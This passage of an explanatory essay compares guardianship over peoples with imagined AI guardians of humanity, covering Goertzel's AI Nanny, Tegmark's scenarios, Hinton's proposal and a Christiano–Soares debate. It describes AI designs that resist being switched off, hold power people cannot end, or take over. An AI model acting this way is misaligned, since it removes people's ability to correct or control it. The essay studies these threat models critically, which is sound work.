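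Iris Marion Young (2005) applies the idea to whole peoples in *Self-determination as non-domination*. She argues that the usual picture of self-determination, a border that outsiders stay behind, leaves out much of what a stronger neighbour can do. The United States seldom interferes directly in Mexico's internal politics, she writes, yet Americans' decisions limit what Mexicans can do. A border also doesn't protect people inside it from mistreatment by their own leaders. Young therefore wants peoples to regulate their relations jointly, so that weaker peoples have a say in decisions that affect them.

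Young takes Indigenous peoples as her model because they usually want control over land and resources but not a separate state, and often want public money too. A council that asks for both autonomy and a subsidy looks inconsistent on the border picture but not on Young's, because a people without money for a school has little use for the right to run one. Her view also complicates a guardian's departure. If the official leaves the valley but the government still decides how much water an upstream dam releases, without consulting anyone in the valley, the valley is still under someone else's power.

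### The welfarist reply

Welfarists believe that the only thing that ultimately matters is how well people's lives go. If the guardian's wards are healthier, safer and happier, with more time for their friends and children, a welfarist will doubt that anyone is worse off. Pettit can say that the wards lack freedom, but they may never notice. It seems strange to let a child die of pneumonia to protect her parents from a power that nobody would have misused.

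This reply is hard to dismiss, because the benefits are real and philosophers are usually not the ones who would lose them. It is also awkward for Kant's view. Parents whose child has pneumonia don't need anyone to tell them what happiness is, since they and the guardian both want her to live.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who shares some of the republicans' concerns, raises a related objection. As Pettit reports it, Kolodny thinks we should care about what happens in the actual world, and asks why it should matter that the master behaves badly in some imaginary one. Kolodny himself objects to inferiority, which requires someone to be aware of it, as when the master flaunts his rank or the servant feels afraid or grateful. He also holds that a person can be inferior only to another person, not to an institution. If the guardian were a government department, Pettit's complaint about domination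 would apply to the department itself, but Kolodny's complaint about inferiority would not.

Pettit answers that two kinds of possibility are easy to confuse. Strangers might one day form a gang and attack you, but no such gang exists, so nobody has power over you yet. A master who could have you whipped already has that power. Pettit is right that the master's power is a fact about the actual world, but he still has to show that it matters when there is no chance of a whipping.

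### Two guardians who do exactly the same things

One way to find out is to compare two imaginary valleys, one eastern and one western, each with 120 people and its own guardian. For fifty years both guardians give the same orders, treat the same illnesses and turn back the same loggers, and the people in the two valleys lead identical lives. Only the people in the eastern valley can dismiss their guardian, in a yearly vote, and they never do.

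The lives as described would probably differ, because people who know that they can dismiss an official tend to argue with him more and fear him less. So suppose that both valleys hold the vote and believe that it counts. Only the guardian has noticed a flaw in the western charter that would let it stay on after losing, and it never loses. Every thought and feeling that occurs in one valley also occurs in the other.

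A welfarist who cares only about experiences must say that the valleys are equally well off. A welfarist who thinks that a life goes better when the person's wishes come true can say that the western valley is worse off, because its villagers want a vote that works and don't have one. Pettit would say that the western guardian dominates its valley, whether or not anyone there knows it. Kant would object to both guardians if they were telling people how to be happy, because voting on who gives the orders doesn't change their purpose.

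Pettit's answer has an odd consequence, because he holds that an agent must know about its power to have it in the full sense. If the western guardian had never read the charter carefully enough to notice the flaw, it would not be dominating anyone, and the villagers would lose their freedom only when it did notice. Still, if the villagers discovered the flaw after fifty years, they would have reason to feel that they had been living by the guardian's permission. A welfarist can attribute this feeling to the shock of learning about a risk the villagers had been running, but they could reasonably mind even if they learned at the same moment that the guardian would never have used the flaw.

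The example also leaves out the best reason for wanting a real vote, because it assumes that both guardians stay good. Suppose instead that each has a 1 per cent chance of going bad in any year. Its chance of going bad within fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If that happened, only the eastern valley could remove its guardian. A welfarist should care about this difference as much as a republican does.

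The vote can also do harm, since the eastern valley might dismiss a good guardian because of a rumour about its vaccines, and children might die as a result. If that were much more likely than the guardian going bad, the western arrangement would save more lives. But the reversibility argument for isolation also supports the vote, because a people that dismisses a good guardian by mistake can usually ask it back, while a people without a vote may have no way to remove a bad one. Someone who knew that the guardian would stay good would have much less reason to insist on the vote, and the main reason left would be Pettit's point.

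A yearly vote isn't enough by Pettit's standards either. The nineteen-year-old woman who wants to leave can't dismiss the guardian by herself, and her neighbours may want to keep it. Pettit thinks citizens should also be able to stop a state from confining them, singling some of them out, or choosing laws they have no control over. By his test, someone who loses a decision should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, rather than a sign that the people in charge were against her.

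Kolodny and another critic, Thomas Simpson, reply that a people strong enough to control the state could itself dominate any individual. Pettit compares the people to drivers who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road. The drivers have no shared plan to attack cyclists, so their cooperation doesn't give them the power to attack. That argument works for drivers, but voters sometimes do have a shared plan to attack a minority. Cherokee voters expelled the descendants of people their nation had enslaved through an ordinary constitutional amendment, and it took a court to stop them. So the eastern valley would need something like a court as well as a vote.

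### Limits on what a people may become

A guardian could also make the vote worthless without changing the charter. If it kept the valley's people from learning medicine, reading contracts or negotiating with loggers, they would keep re-electing it because they could not manage without it.

A guardian needs a stronger justification for capping its wards' development than for banning a particular act. If it bans learning chemistry, rather than just fishing with dynamite, it rules out things that nobody has thought of yet, so neither the guardian nor its wards can tell what would be lost. The ban also binds people who are not yet born and can't object. Kant saw part of this problem when he argued, against hereditary nobles, that nobody may stop those below him from rising to his own level through talent, hard work and luck. A guardian that keeps its wards permanently less capable than itself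 is doing much the same thing as those nobles.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had a similar idea about children. Darby (2013) explains in *The child's right to an open future* that Feinberg thought children have "rights in trust", which they can't use until they are adults. A four-year-old can't choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate her right to do so later by closing off the choice before she is old enough to make it.

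*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) uses *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as its test case. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about fourteen, and train them at home for farm life. The parents argued that high school would draw the children away from their community and faith. To someone who accepts Feinberg's view, the parents came close to admitting that the children might have chosen differently if they had stayed in school.

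It is harder to say how open a future has to be. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that Amish children may grow up to live by values they sincerely endorse, which is one ordinary meaning of autonomy. Feinberg therefore needs to say that they have too few options. But options can't simply be counted. A child who spends her youth in school could become an engineer, but she will probably never know a forest as well as a child who grew up hunting in it. Every upbringing rules out some options, so parents can't have a duty to keep them all open.

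The idea of holding rights in trust fits peoples less well than children. Children grow up on a fairly predictable schedule, but a people has no childhood, contrary to what Vitoria and Mill thought. Anyone who talks about holding a people's rights in trust has already assumed the role of parent. The objection to permanently closing off someone else's choice still applies to peoples, because a trustee must eventually hand over the property, and under a permanent cap the trustee never does.

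Some limits could pass this test. If one family in the valley wanted to build a dam that would flood everyone else's gardens, stopping it would keep more futures open than it closed. To justify a cap this way, a guardian would have to show that the development would destroy other people's choices, that a narrower rule would not prevent this, and that the people under the cap could have it reviewed by someone other than the guardian.

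### Elwin and Ghurye

Shortly before India's independence, two scholars disagreed about what its tribal peoples should become. One was Verrier Elwin, an English clergyman who had joined Gandhi's movement, left the Church and settled among the forest peoples of central India. One of these peoples, the Baiga, cleared patches of forest, burned the timber and sowed seed in the ash. They thought it wrong to tear the earth with a plough. Colonial foresters had banned this kind of farming except in one small reserve.

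In *The Baiga* (1939), Elwin proposed "a sort of National Park" where the Baiga and their neighbours could farm and hunt in their own way. A commissioner would run it and keep out moneylenders, missionaries and most other outsiders. Indian nationalists were appalled and accused Elwin of wanting to keep human beings in a zoo for anthropologists. People held the phrase "national park" against him for the rest of his life.

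The sociologist G. S. Ghurye made the scholarly case against him in 1943. Ghurye argued that most of India's tribes had lived alongside Hindus for centuries and were really "backward Hindus". They fell into debt and lost land for the same reasons as other poor farmers, including British land law. Ghurye thought they would do better joining the rest of Hindu society than living apart under a special official. He also distrusted the timing, because Britain had recently excluded many tribal areas from the authority of India's elected provincial governments.

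Ghurye was right that few of these peoples were isolated, so a park designed on the assumption that they were would have been based on a false picture of them. But he was too hopeful about assimilation. Tribal families who joined Hindu society were likely to enter it near the bottom, with little land and low status. Elwin better understood what the Baiga were losing. They had themselves petitioned for the right to go on farming in the ash, and his park would have given them that right, but it would also have given one commissioner the power to decide what else could reach them.

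Neither plan let the tribes decide much. A park can keep people as they are, and assimilation can remove a language within two generations, after which nobody can choose to go back to it. Whether Elwin's park would have been a cap depends on whether a Baiga who wanted a plough, a school or a job in town could have had one.

Elwin soon dropped the idea. In the 1950s he advised the government on the hill peoples of the north-eastern frontier, and wrote that he wanted change to come at a speed they could absorb, without a flood of officials and traders. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru agreed that they should develop "along the lines of their own genius". The region is now the state of Arunachal Pradesh, which has had its own elected government for decades. Indians from elsewhere still need a permit to enter, but residents are free to travel, study and vote.

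### May a way of life be kept for other people's benefit?

Elwin's critics suspected that the park was really for people like him. Outsiders do benefit from other people's ways of life. Davis (1997), in *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, writes that Americans would understand their own constitutional freedoms far less well without the Amish, Jehovah's Witnesses and other minorities who went to court over them. When a language dies, the world loses knowledge of plants, stories and ways of thinking that nobody else has.

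This is a good reason for outsiders to make sacrifices, such as spending public money on forest guards, paying for a dictionary, or leaving oil in the ground. But it can't justify making the people themselves go without something they want. If a Baiga woman wants a plough, scholars have no claim on her labour just because they take pleasure in her neighbours' ash fields. Kant wrote that nobody may become "like a domestic animal", kept for whatever purpose another person chooses, even if the owner promised not to hurt them.

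A welfarist can't so firmly rule out forcing people to preserve their way of life for the benefit of others. If millions of people would each gain a little from knowing that an ancient way of life continues, and 120 people would lose a fair amount by having to continue it, the total gain could outweigh the loss and justify forcing them. Most welfarists would look for a way to avoid that conclusion, for example by pointing out that admirers could pay the 120 instead.

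Pettit notes that an offer people can refuse adds to their existing options, while one they can't refuse works like a penalty. Suppose a foundation offers the valley a clinic on condition that everyone keeps living in traditional houses. If the residents could get a clinic from someone else, they are free to refuse. But if their children are sick and there is no other doctor within a week's walk, the foundation is in effect deciding what kind of houses they live in.

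## What would an AI guardian of humanity protect, and what would it forbid?

So far every guardian has been a person or a government, and none has been competent enough to settle the argument. Several people have described an AI that might be. Some want to build it, and others invented one to make readers think about what future they wanted. They also disagree about whether it would protect everyone's life, people's freedom to choose how they live, or only a few human specimens.

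### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the most detailed proposal. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, begins with the worry that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments are too slow to keep watch. He thought nobody could halt this, and nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. So he suggested building a lesser AI first, to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity. (The Singularity is the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that humans can't foresee what comes next.)

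The Nanny would be perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Goertzel calls this "somewhat above the human level", which sounds modest only beside the machines he wanted to postpone. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its designers would give it these goals:

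1. A strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
2. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water and housing.
3. A mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
4. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance.
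5. A mandate to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.
6. A mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Most of the prohibitions come from the third goal, which forbids technologies that threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. This is very broad. It covers rival AI and engineered plagues, but also anything that would let people hide from the Nanny or disable it, including an off switch.

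Under the fourth goal, the Nanny estimates what people would think of each action if they knew its plans, without holding a vote. These estimates might stop it from demolishing a city, but they give people no procedure for dismissing the Nanny.

Goertzel chose the name "Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so humans would never take charge. He hoped that by then some people would have merged with powerful AI minds and others could stay as they were if they preferred. He suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years if the research failed. He recommended patience if it succeeded after only twenty years, since everyone would still have to wait out the other 180.

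Goertzel answered most of the obvious objections in the article. Some people feared that the Nanny would become a tyrant. He replied that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to turn greedy. This answers part of Dahl's worry about guardians, but Goertzel also wrote into the Nanny's goals that it should stay more powerful than any human for 200 years, so it would hold on to power even without greed. He conceded that setting it up would take either unusual cooperation between governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. He answered only "Oops" when someone asked what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

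He recommended the Nanny only tentatively. He found it odious, as he did government, and described the article as a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms. One of the five premises of his argument was that a permanent limit on new technology is undesirable.

In the journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel said that the builders of an AI Nanny might want to delay the Singularity or to forestall it "eternally", without saying that they should. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity came within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be that humans or human-level AI had given up trying to bring one about. Goertzel offered the Nanny as a plausible way for that to happen.

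He later took a different direction in his own work and in 2017 helped found SingularityNET, which aims to develop AI as a decentralised network that no single party owns.

### Is a limited guardian easier to make safe?

Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a fully beneficial superintelligence. But in 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI.

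The list of goals shows why, since the Nanny has to interpret "disease" correctly, identify which technologies are threats, and predict what billions of people would object to if they understood its plans. If it gets any of these wrong, it can use its robots to act on the mistake. In reply to a similar complaint, Goertzel said that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and that the Nanny avoids this by not rewriting itself. That does remove one hard problem, but it doesn't help with specifying the goals in the first place, which he admitted was a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard was to make the Nanny open to correction, though he saw that it might misinterpret that goal too.

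A less capable AI might avoid some of this. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that Goertzel's version is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He proposes a temporary worldwide surveillance system, built from simpler AI, that would look only for people trying to create a dangerous superintelligence. Its owners could presumably switch it off, but then the real guardian would be those owners, a government or company that could watch everyone on Earth.

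Even a Nanny that worked perfectly might leave humanity much as it is. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, rank the possible outcomes of advanced AI by how well people fare. The lowest is a world with at least one survivor, possibly in a "zoo". They expect an AI Nanny to produce the second-best outcome, "Better now", in which civilisation keeps almost its present form but has less disease and crime and more goods. They consider this acceptable, but they also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classes anything short of the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk. By that definition, "Better now" would be a catastrophe if it lasted for ever.

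### Four guardians from *Life 3.0*

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. He did not present any of them as a forecast. According to a reader's notes on the book (sive.rs, *Life 3.0*), he thinks it is a mistake to ask passively what will happen, and wants people to ask which future they would like. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In four of them, a powerful AI keeps people alive and decides the conditions they live under.

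In the benevolent dictator scenario, an AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. According to sive.rs, the AI divides the Earth into sectors for people to choose between. There are sectors for art, learning, pleasure and computer games, one for each of many religions, and one where people live off the land without fear of famine. Some rules apply everywhere, such as the ban on harming others, and each sector adds its own. Anyone who breaks the rules goes to a prison sector for retraining or, in some cases, dies at once. This guardian protects many ways of living, but it drew up the sectors, and anyone who wants a new one would have to persuade it to create it.

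The protector god aims to maximize human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People still feel in control when they aren't, much as the villagers in the western valley kept a vote that might not have worked. Staying hidden also limits how much good the AI can do. It could perhaps cure every child with leukaemia tomorrow, but that would reveal its existence, so it lets some of them die.

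The gatekeeper's only task is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. People have plenty of robot helpers that are slightly less intelligent than they are, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

An all-powerful AI zookeeper keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. It protects the species, or a sample of it, but not anyone's plans.

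Tegmark has since argued against handing over control at all. In October 2025 his institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports that, in an interview a year later about AI as a new species, he asked why we should agree to something that would leave humans no longer in charge of the Earth. He pointed out that people keep horses because they are useful or likeable, but kill ants that get in the way. He thought that if robots wanted to cover California with data centres, they might treat residents who tried to save their houses as an obstacle.

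### Keeping humans because they are interesting, or because the AI cares

In 2023 Elon Musk told Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because we are an interesting part of it. He founded the AI company xAI that year with the stated aim of understanding the universe, and he has repeated the argument since.

Curiosity is a weak form of protection, since biologists find mice interesting and still keep them in cages. An AI could satisfy its curiosity by keeping only a few thousand people, or by running experiments that none of them would agree to. Musk could answer that free people are more interesting than caged ones because they keep doing unexpected things. That may be true, but our freedom would then depend on our staying interesting. A scholar's pleasure in the Baiga's ash fields gave him no claim on their labour, and it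 is hard to see why an AI's interest in us would give it any claim on us.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care about people for their own sake. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like maternal instincts into it, arguing that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and doubts that technology companies can keep people "dominant" over it. He said he did not know how anyone would build such instincts technically.

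Hinton repeated the idea in New York in the spring of 2026, and cognitive scientists then disputed whether AI is a new kind of being or just a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In September he said that AI systems do not yet have our well-being as their main concern, only "whatever goal you give them" (quoted in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). The next month, in Tenerife, he again contrasted an AI that mothers a helpless baby with one that works as an obedient assistant, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether the protective drive would last in a system that can change its own code.

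The comparison with a mother doesn't settle how much humans would decide for themselves. A baby controls its mother in that she gets up when it cries, but she still decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it may play with scissors. A good mother also expects her child to grow up and stop obeying her, whereas humans might never catch up with an AI that keeps improving. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher who spoke at Ai4, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

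### What would a slightly kind AI do with us?

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about whether humanity could end up with an unplanned guardian, an AI that takes over the world with goals of its own but spares us because it cares very slightly about weaker creatures.

Christiano thought an AI might be kind enough to spare humanity. He pointed out that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want, though the creatures can't make them. AI might do the same because humans are our only example of a highly intelligent mind, and because AI learns from human writing and has good reason to seem kind during training. An AI that controlled resources across much of the universe could let humanity carry on in its own way using perhaps a trillionth of them. Christiano still wanted to avoid a takeover, which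 he gave about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

Soares doubted that even humans are kind in this sense, and thought the word could mean too many different things. An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, and then only the most careful and conscientious people might end up alive and well. He gave the example of teenagers, who often hold foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. It isn't even clear what granting a baby's wishes would mean, or whether those wishes would include growing up.

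Or the AI might improve us first. Soares guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, we would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than give them what they already wanted. We would feel kind while doing it. An AI might change humans in the same spirit, towards something it values and we don't.

Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help anyone this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the plan, they try another. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy and self-determination, and an AI needn't solve deep philosophical problems to notice that people don't want it to murder them. Another participant asked why the worst case wouldn't be leaving the aliens alone. Someone afraid of ruining them could decline to give them any power or wisdom, which is more or less a no-contact policy.

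Soares had a good answer to the point about consulting people. He worried less that they would hate the AI's help than that they would agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Asking permission doesn't prevent this, especially if the AI is much cleverer than the people it asks. Christiano's reply rules out the crudest disasters if the AI's kindness resembles ordinary human kindness, but they disagreed about whether it would. By the end Soares had shifted slightly, giving at least a one in a thousand chance to an AI that preserves the people who already exist but warps them, though he seems to have still thought it more likely that everyone would die.

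Others raised objections that neither had fully addressed. Humans spend far more on raising animals to eat than on animal welfare, so a little kindness may not prevent harm when it conflicts with a stronger desire. One later contributor argued that people learned to care for each other well partly because those being cared for could complain and force changes. Nobody could do that once an AI had taken over.

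In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The guardians side by side

| Guardian | What it protects | What it forbids | For how long | Do people know? | Can they end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Lives, health and time to plan | Any technology that threatens its work | Up to 200 years, perhaps renewed | Yes, since it takes their suggestions | No, though strong opposition restrains particular actions |
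| Narrow AI Nanny | Humanity, from a dangerous superintelligence | Building one | Temporarily | Not specified | Its owners probably can |
| Benevolent dictator | Lives and a choice of ways to live | Harming others and breaking a sector's rules | No end given | Yes | No |
| Protector god | Happiness and the feeling of control | Nothing openly | No end given | Many doubt it exists | No |
| Gatekeeper | The world from a second superintelligence | Creating one, and in effect most new technology | For ever | Not specified | No |
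| Zookeeper | Some humans | Not specified, but they feel captive | No end given | Yes | No |
| Musk's curious AI | Humans as a subject of interest | Not specified | While humans stay interesting | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hinton's AI mother | People's lives and well-being | Not specified | While the instinct lasts | Presumably | Only if it responds to them, as a mother does |
| Christiano's slightly kind AI | What people want, at little cost to itself | Using most of the universe's resources | Not specified | Presumably | No |

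Musk and Hinton both explain why an AI would keep humans alive, but neither says what it would forbid, so those cells are marked "not specified". This omission is a weakness in their proposals, because an AI that cares about humans might forbid a great deal.

### A ban on rival AI, or a cap on development?

A ban on rival AI is much easier to defend than a general cap on development because it forbids only one act, building another superintelligence. A second superintelligence could destroy everyone's choices at once, so preventing it is like stopping a family from building a dam that would flood the rest of the valley.

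Narrow bans tend to widen when somebody has to enforce them. Turchin and colleagues list scarce resources an authority could restrict to prevent dangerous AI. Chip factories are the scarcest, with about 200 in the world when they wrote. The list also includes supercomputers, electricity, internet access, programmers and knowledge of how to create AI. These restrictions all have the same aim, but people would give up far more under some than others. Closing the factories would also leave hospitals without new computers, and restricting the knowledge would mean deciding what people may study.

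The gatekeeper has the narrowest aim of all, but it could still end technological progress. This could happen if most future inventions need a superintelligence to think of them and the gatekeeper declines to help, or if many kinds of research lead to superintelligence and it has to block them all. The gatekeeper also tolerates people who merge with machines, but a woman who keeps adding computing power to her brain will at some point become a rival superintelligence. If the gatekeeper stops her, it limits what people may become as well as what machines they may build.

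The Nanny's rule is a cap from the start, because it covers any technology that threatens the Nanny's work. The best defence of the cap is that it would lift after two hundred years. If the Nanny also abolished involuntary death, as it is supposed to, the people who first lived under the cap could still be alive when it lifted. Goertzel relied on this when he told his readers to be patient. Under a human guardian, nobody alive at the beginning would see the end, because two hundred years is about eight generations.

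For a cap to be justified, someone other than the guardian would also have to review it. In the table, only the narrow Nanny clearly allows this, since its owners could arrange a review. People may tell Goertzel's Nanny that it has misread its goals, but the Nanny decides whether they are right.

### Humans must keep control

Governments have mostly rejected putting an AI in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what we want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong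 and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Human limits on AI and AI limits on humans are easy to confuse because either could include a ban on building superintelligence. Suppose an engineer arrives at work and finds the data centre locked. If a government inspector locked it under an international agreement, she can appeal, campaign or vote for another government, but she can do none of these if a gatekeeper AI locked it. The difference matters little to her that morning, but it would matter a great deal ten years later if new research showed that the ban was unnecessary and people wanted to lift it.

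Burnham's principle rules out Goertzel's Nanny, since nobody could step in once it was running. The principle still allows humans to use AI as a guard if they stay in control of it. For example, elected governments could use something like Turchin's narrow system to find secret data centres, as long as they could inspect the system and switch it off.

But human control might put the wrong people in charge. Turchin and colleagues think that a UN agency with enough power to enforce limits on AI would in effect be a world government. Two more of Tegmark's scenarios, as Conn summarises them, show how human control could go badly. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence and bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce unimaginable wealth and technology, which could do good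 or harm depending on who controls it. Everyone outside the controlling group could be as powerless as they would be under a machine. Burnham is right that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes governments that never face a competitive election.

The principle also assumes that people can control a system much cleverer than they are. Britain's AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If these methods don't work, governments can keep their promise only by stopping anyone from building such a system.

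Hinton doubts that humans can stay dominant, but in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. This is consistent with wanting a machine that cares about people, because containment could give researchers time to find out whether anyone can build one and whether it would still care after rewriting itself.

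## Which lessons carry over from isolated peoples to humanity under AI?

In May 2008, after Funai had sighted and photographed an isolated group, the writer Lincoln Cannon reflected on why many people think it right to leave such groups alone. Cannon (2008), in *Protecting Primitive Civilizations*, did not mention AI but wondered whether more advanced civilisations were living around us. If so, we would know little about them, could do little to them, and would "depend without awareness on their benevolence".

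Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that an aligned AI, meaning one that acts as people would want it to, might treat humanity as India treats the Sentinelese. The Sentinelese offer India nothing, live on an island that others could use, and have killed visitors, yet India leaves them alone even though it could overwhelm them. On this view, a truly benevolent power would not let anyone live without medicine, but an aligned one would respect people's choice to do so. One reply is that this would be better than extinction, but that humanity should hope for more, because the Sentinelese would be better off living more like everyone else.

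The argument relies on the Sentinelese, the most fortunate people in the Andamans. The Great Andamanese had a penal colony on their land and the Jarawa have a road through theirs, while nobody has wanted North Sentinel badly enough to take it. So the Sentinelese case shows that a strong power can leave a weak people alone, not that it usually will. We are also guessing that India is doing what the islanders want, since nobody has been able to ask them. Humanity's position under a powerful AI would also differ from theirs in several ways, some of which would help us.

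### Are we the ants?

Peoples under guardianship were as intelligent as their guardians. The Cherokees had a written constitution when the Supreme Court compared them to a ward, and American tribes often managed their forests better than federal foresters did. Guardians who claimed to know best were usually wrong, but a superintelligence that claimed this might be right, which would remove one of the best objections to guardianship. Guardianship also commonly ended when wards learned enough to take over the guardian's work, and humans might never learn enough to take over from a superintelligence.

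In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores how bad this could be by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them. The chapter is mostly short memoirs by the humans. In the first, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying. In the second, people enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

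The next three memoirs limit the humans more tightly. In one, they may study the world but not act on what they learn. In another, they may only give the ants information, and in the third, they may only do things that an ant would recognise. In all three, a fungus destroys many colonies, although the humans know what it is.

The sixth memoir describes something like a no-contact policy. The Ant Hill is sacred, so nobody may alter it or move ants into space. Humans may otherwise do as they like, and they have filled Mars with laboratories and taken over other planets to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants don't know what a planet is. Conitzer grants that some readers may find this acceptable, but points out that the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if they had to live in slightly different hills. Elwin's plan for the Baiga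 raised the same difficulty, although the Baiga, unlike the ants, could have asked for something they wanted, such as a plough.

In the seventh, a junior engineer is building a spaceship to carry some ants at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which long ago gave up asking the ants, has decided that they would probably want this if they could understand it, though its members disagreed. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has an answer, since an ant that understood the choice would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

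The Council is more conscientious than any of the officials who ruled Indigenous peoples, but its wards can't correct it. Indian officials who wondered whether the Jarawa wanted schools could have asked them. Pandya asked some Jarawa and got a clear answer.

We may not be as far below a superintelligence as ants are below us. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. In that case humans could still contribute to decisions, with a lot of help. Conitzer is sceptical, partly because humans appeared so recently that we have little reason to think we are near the limit of intelligence, and because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

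Mathematics offers some more encouraging evidence. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. In July 2026, mathematicians used the AI model Claude Fable to find a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, and shows that it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone who can multiply fractions can check.

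A reader must also check that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere, which takes a brief calculation. Finding the map was much harder. Each of its three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, but nearly 1,300 coefficients had to cancel, so Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

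So people can check some things they could not have found and don't completely understand, whereas ants can't check an antifungal. But the counterexample was easy to check because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what would count as one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a guardian's plan for humanity is good, or whether the guardian will keep to it.

### What might an AI want?

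Much of the harm that guardians did arose because settlers wanted land for grazing and Australian households wanted cheap servants. An AI would need neither, so it would lack those motives, but it would still need electricity, raw materials and somewhere to put its machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems could outcompete people for land and energy. People might then be unable to afford necessities even while the economy was growing.

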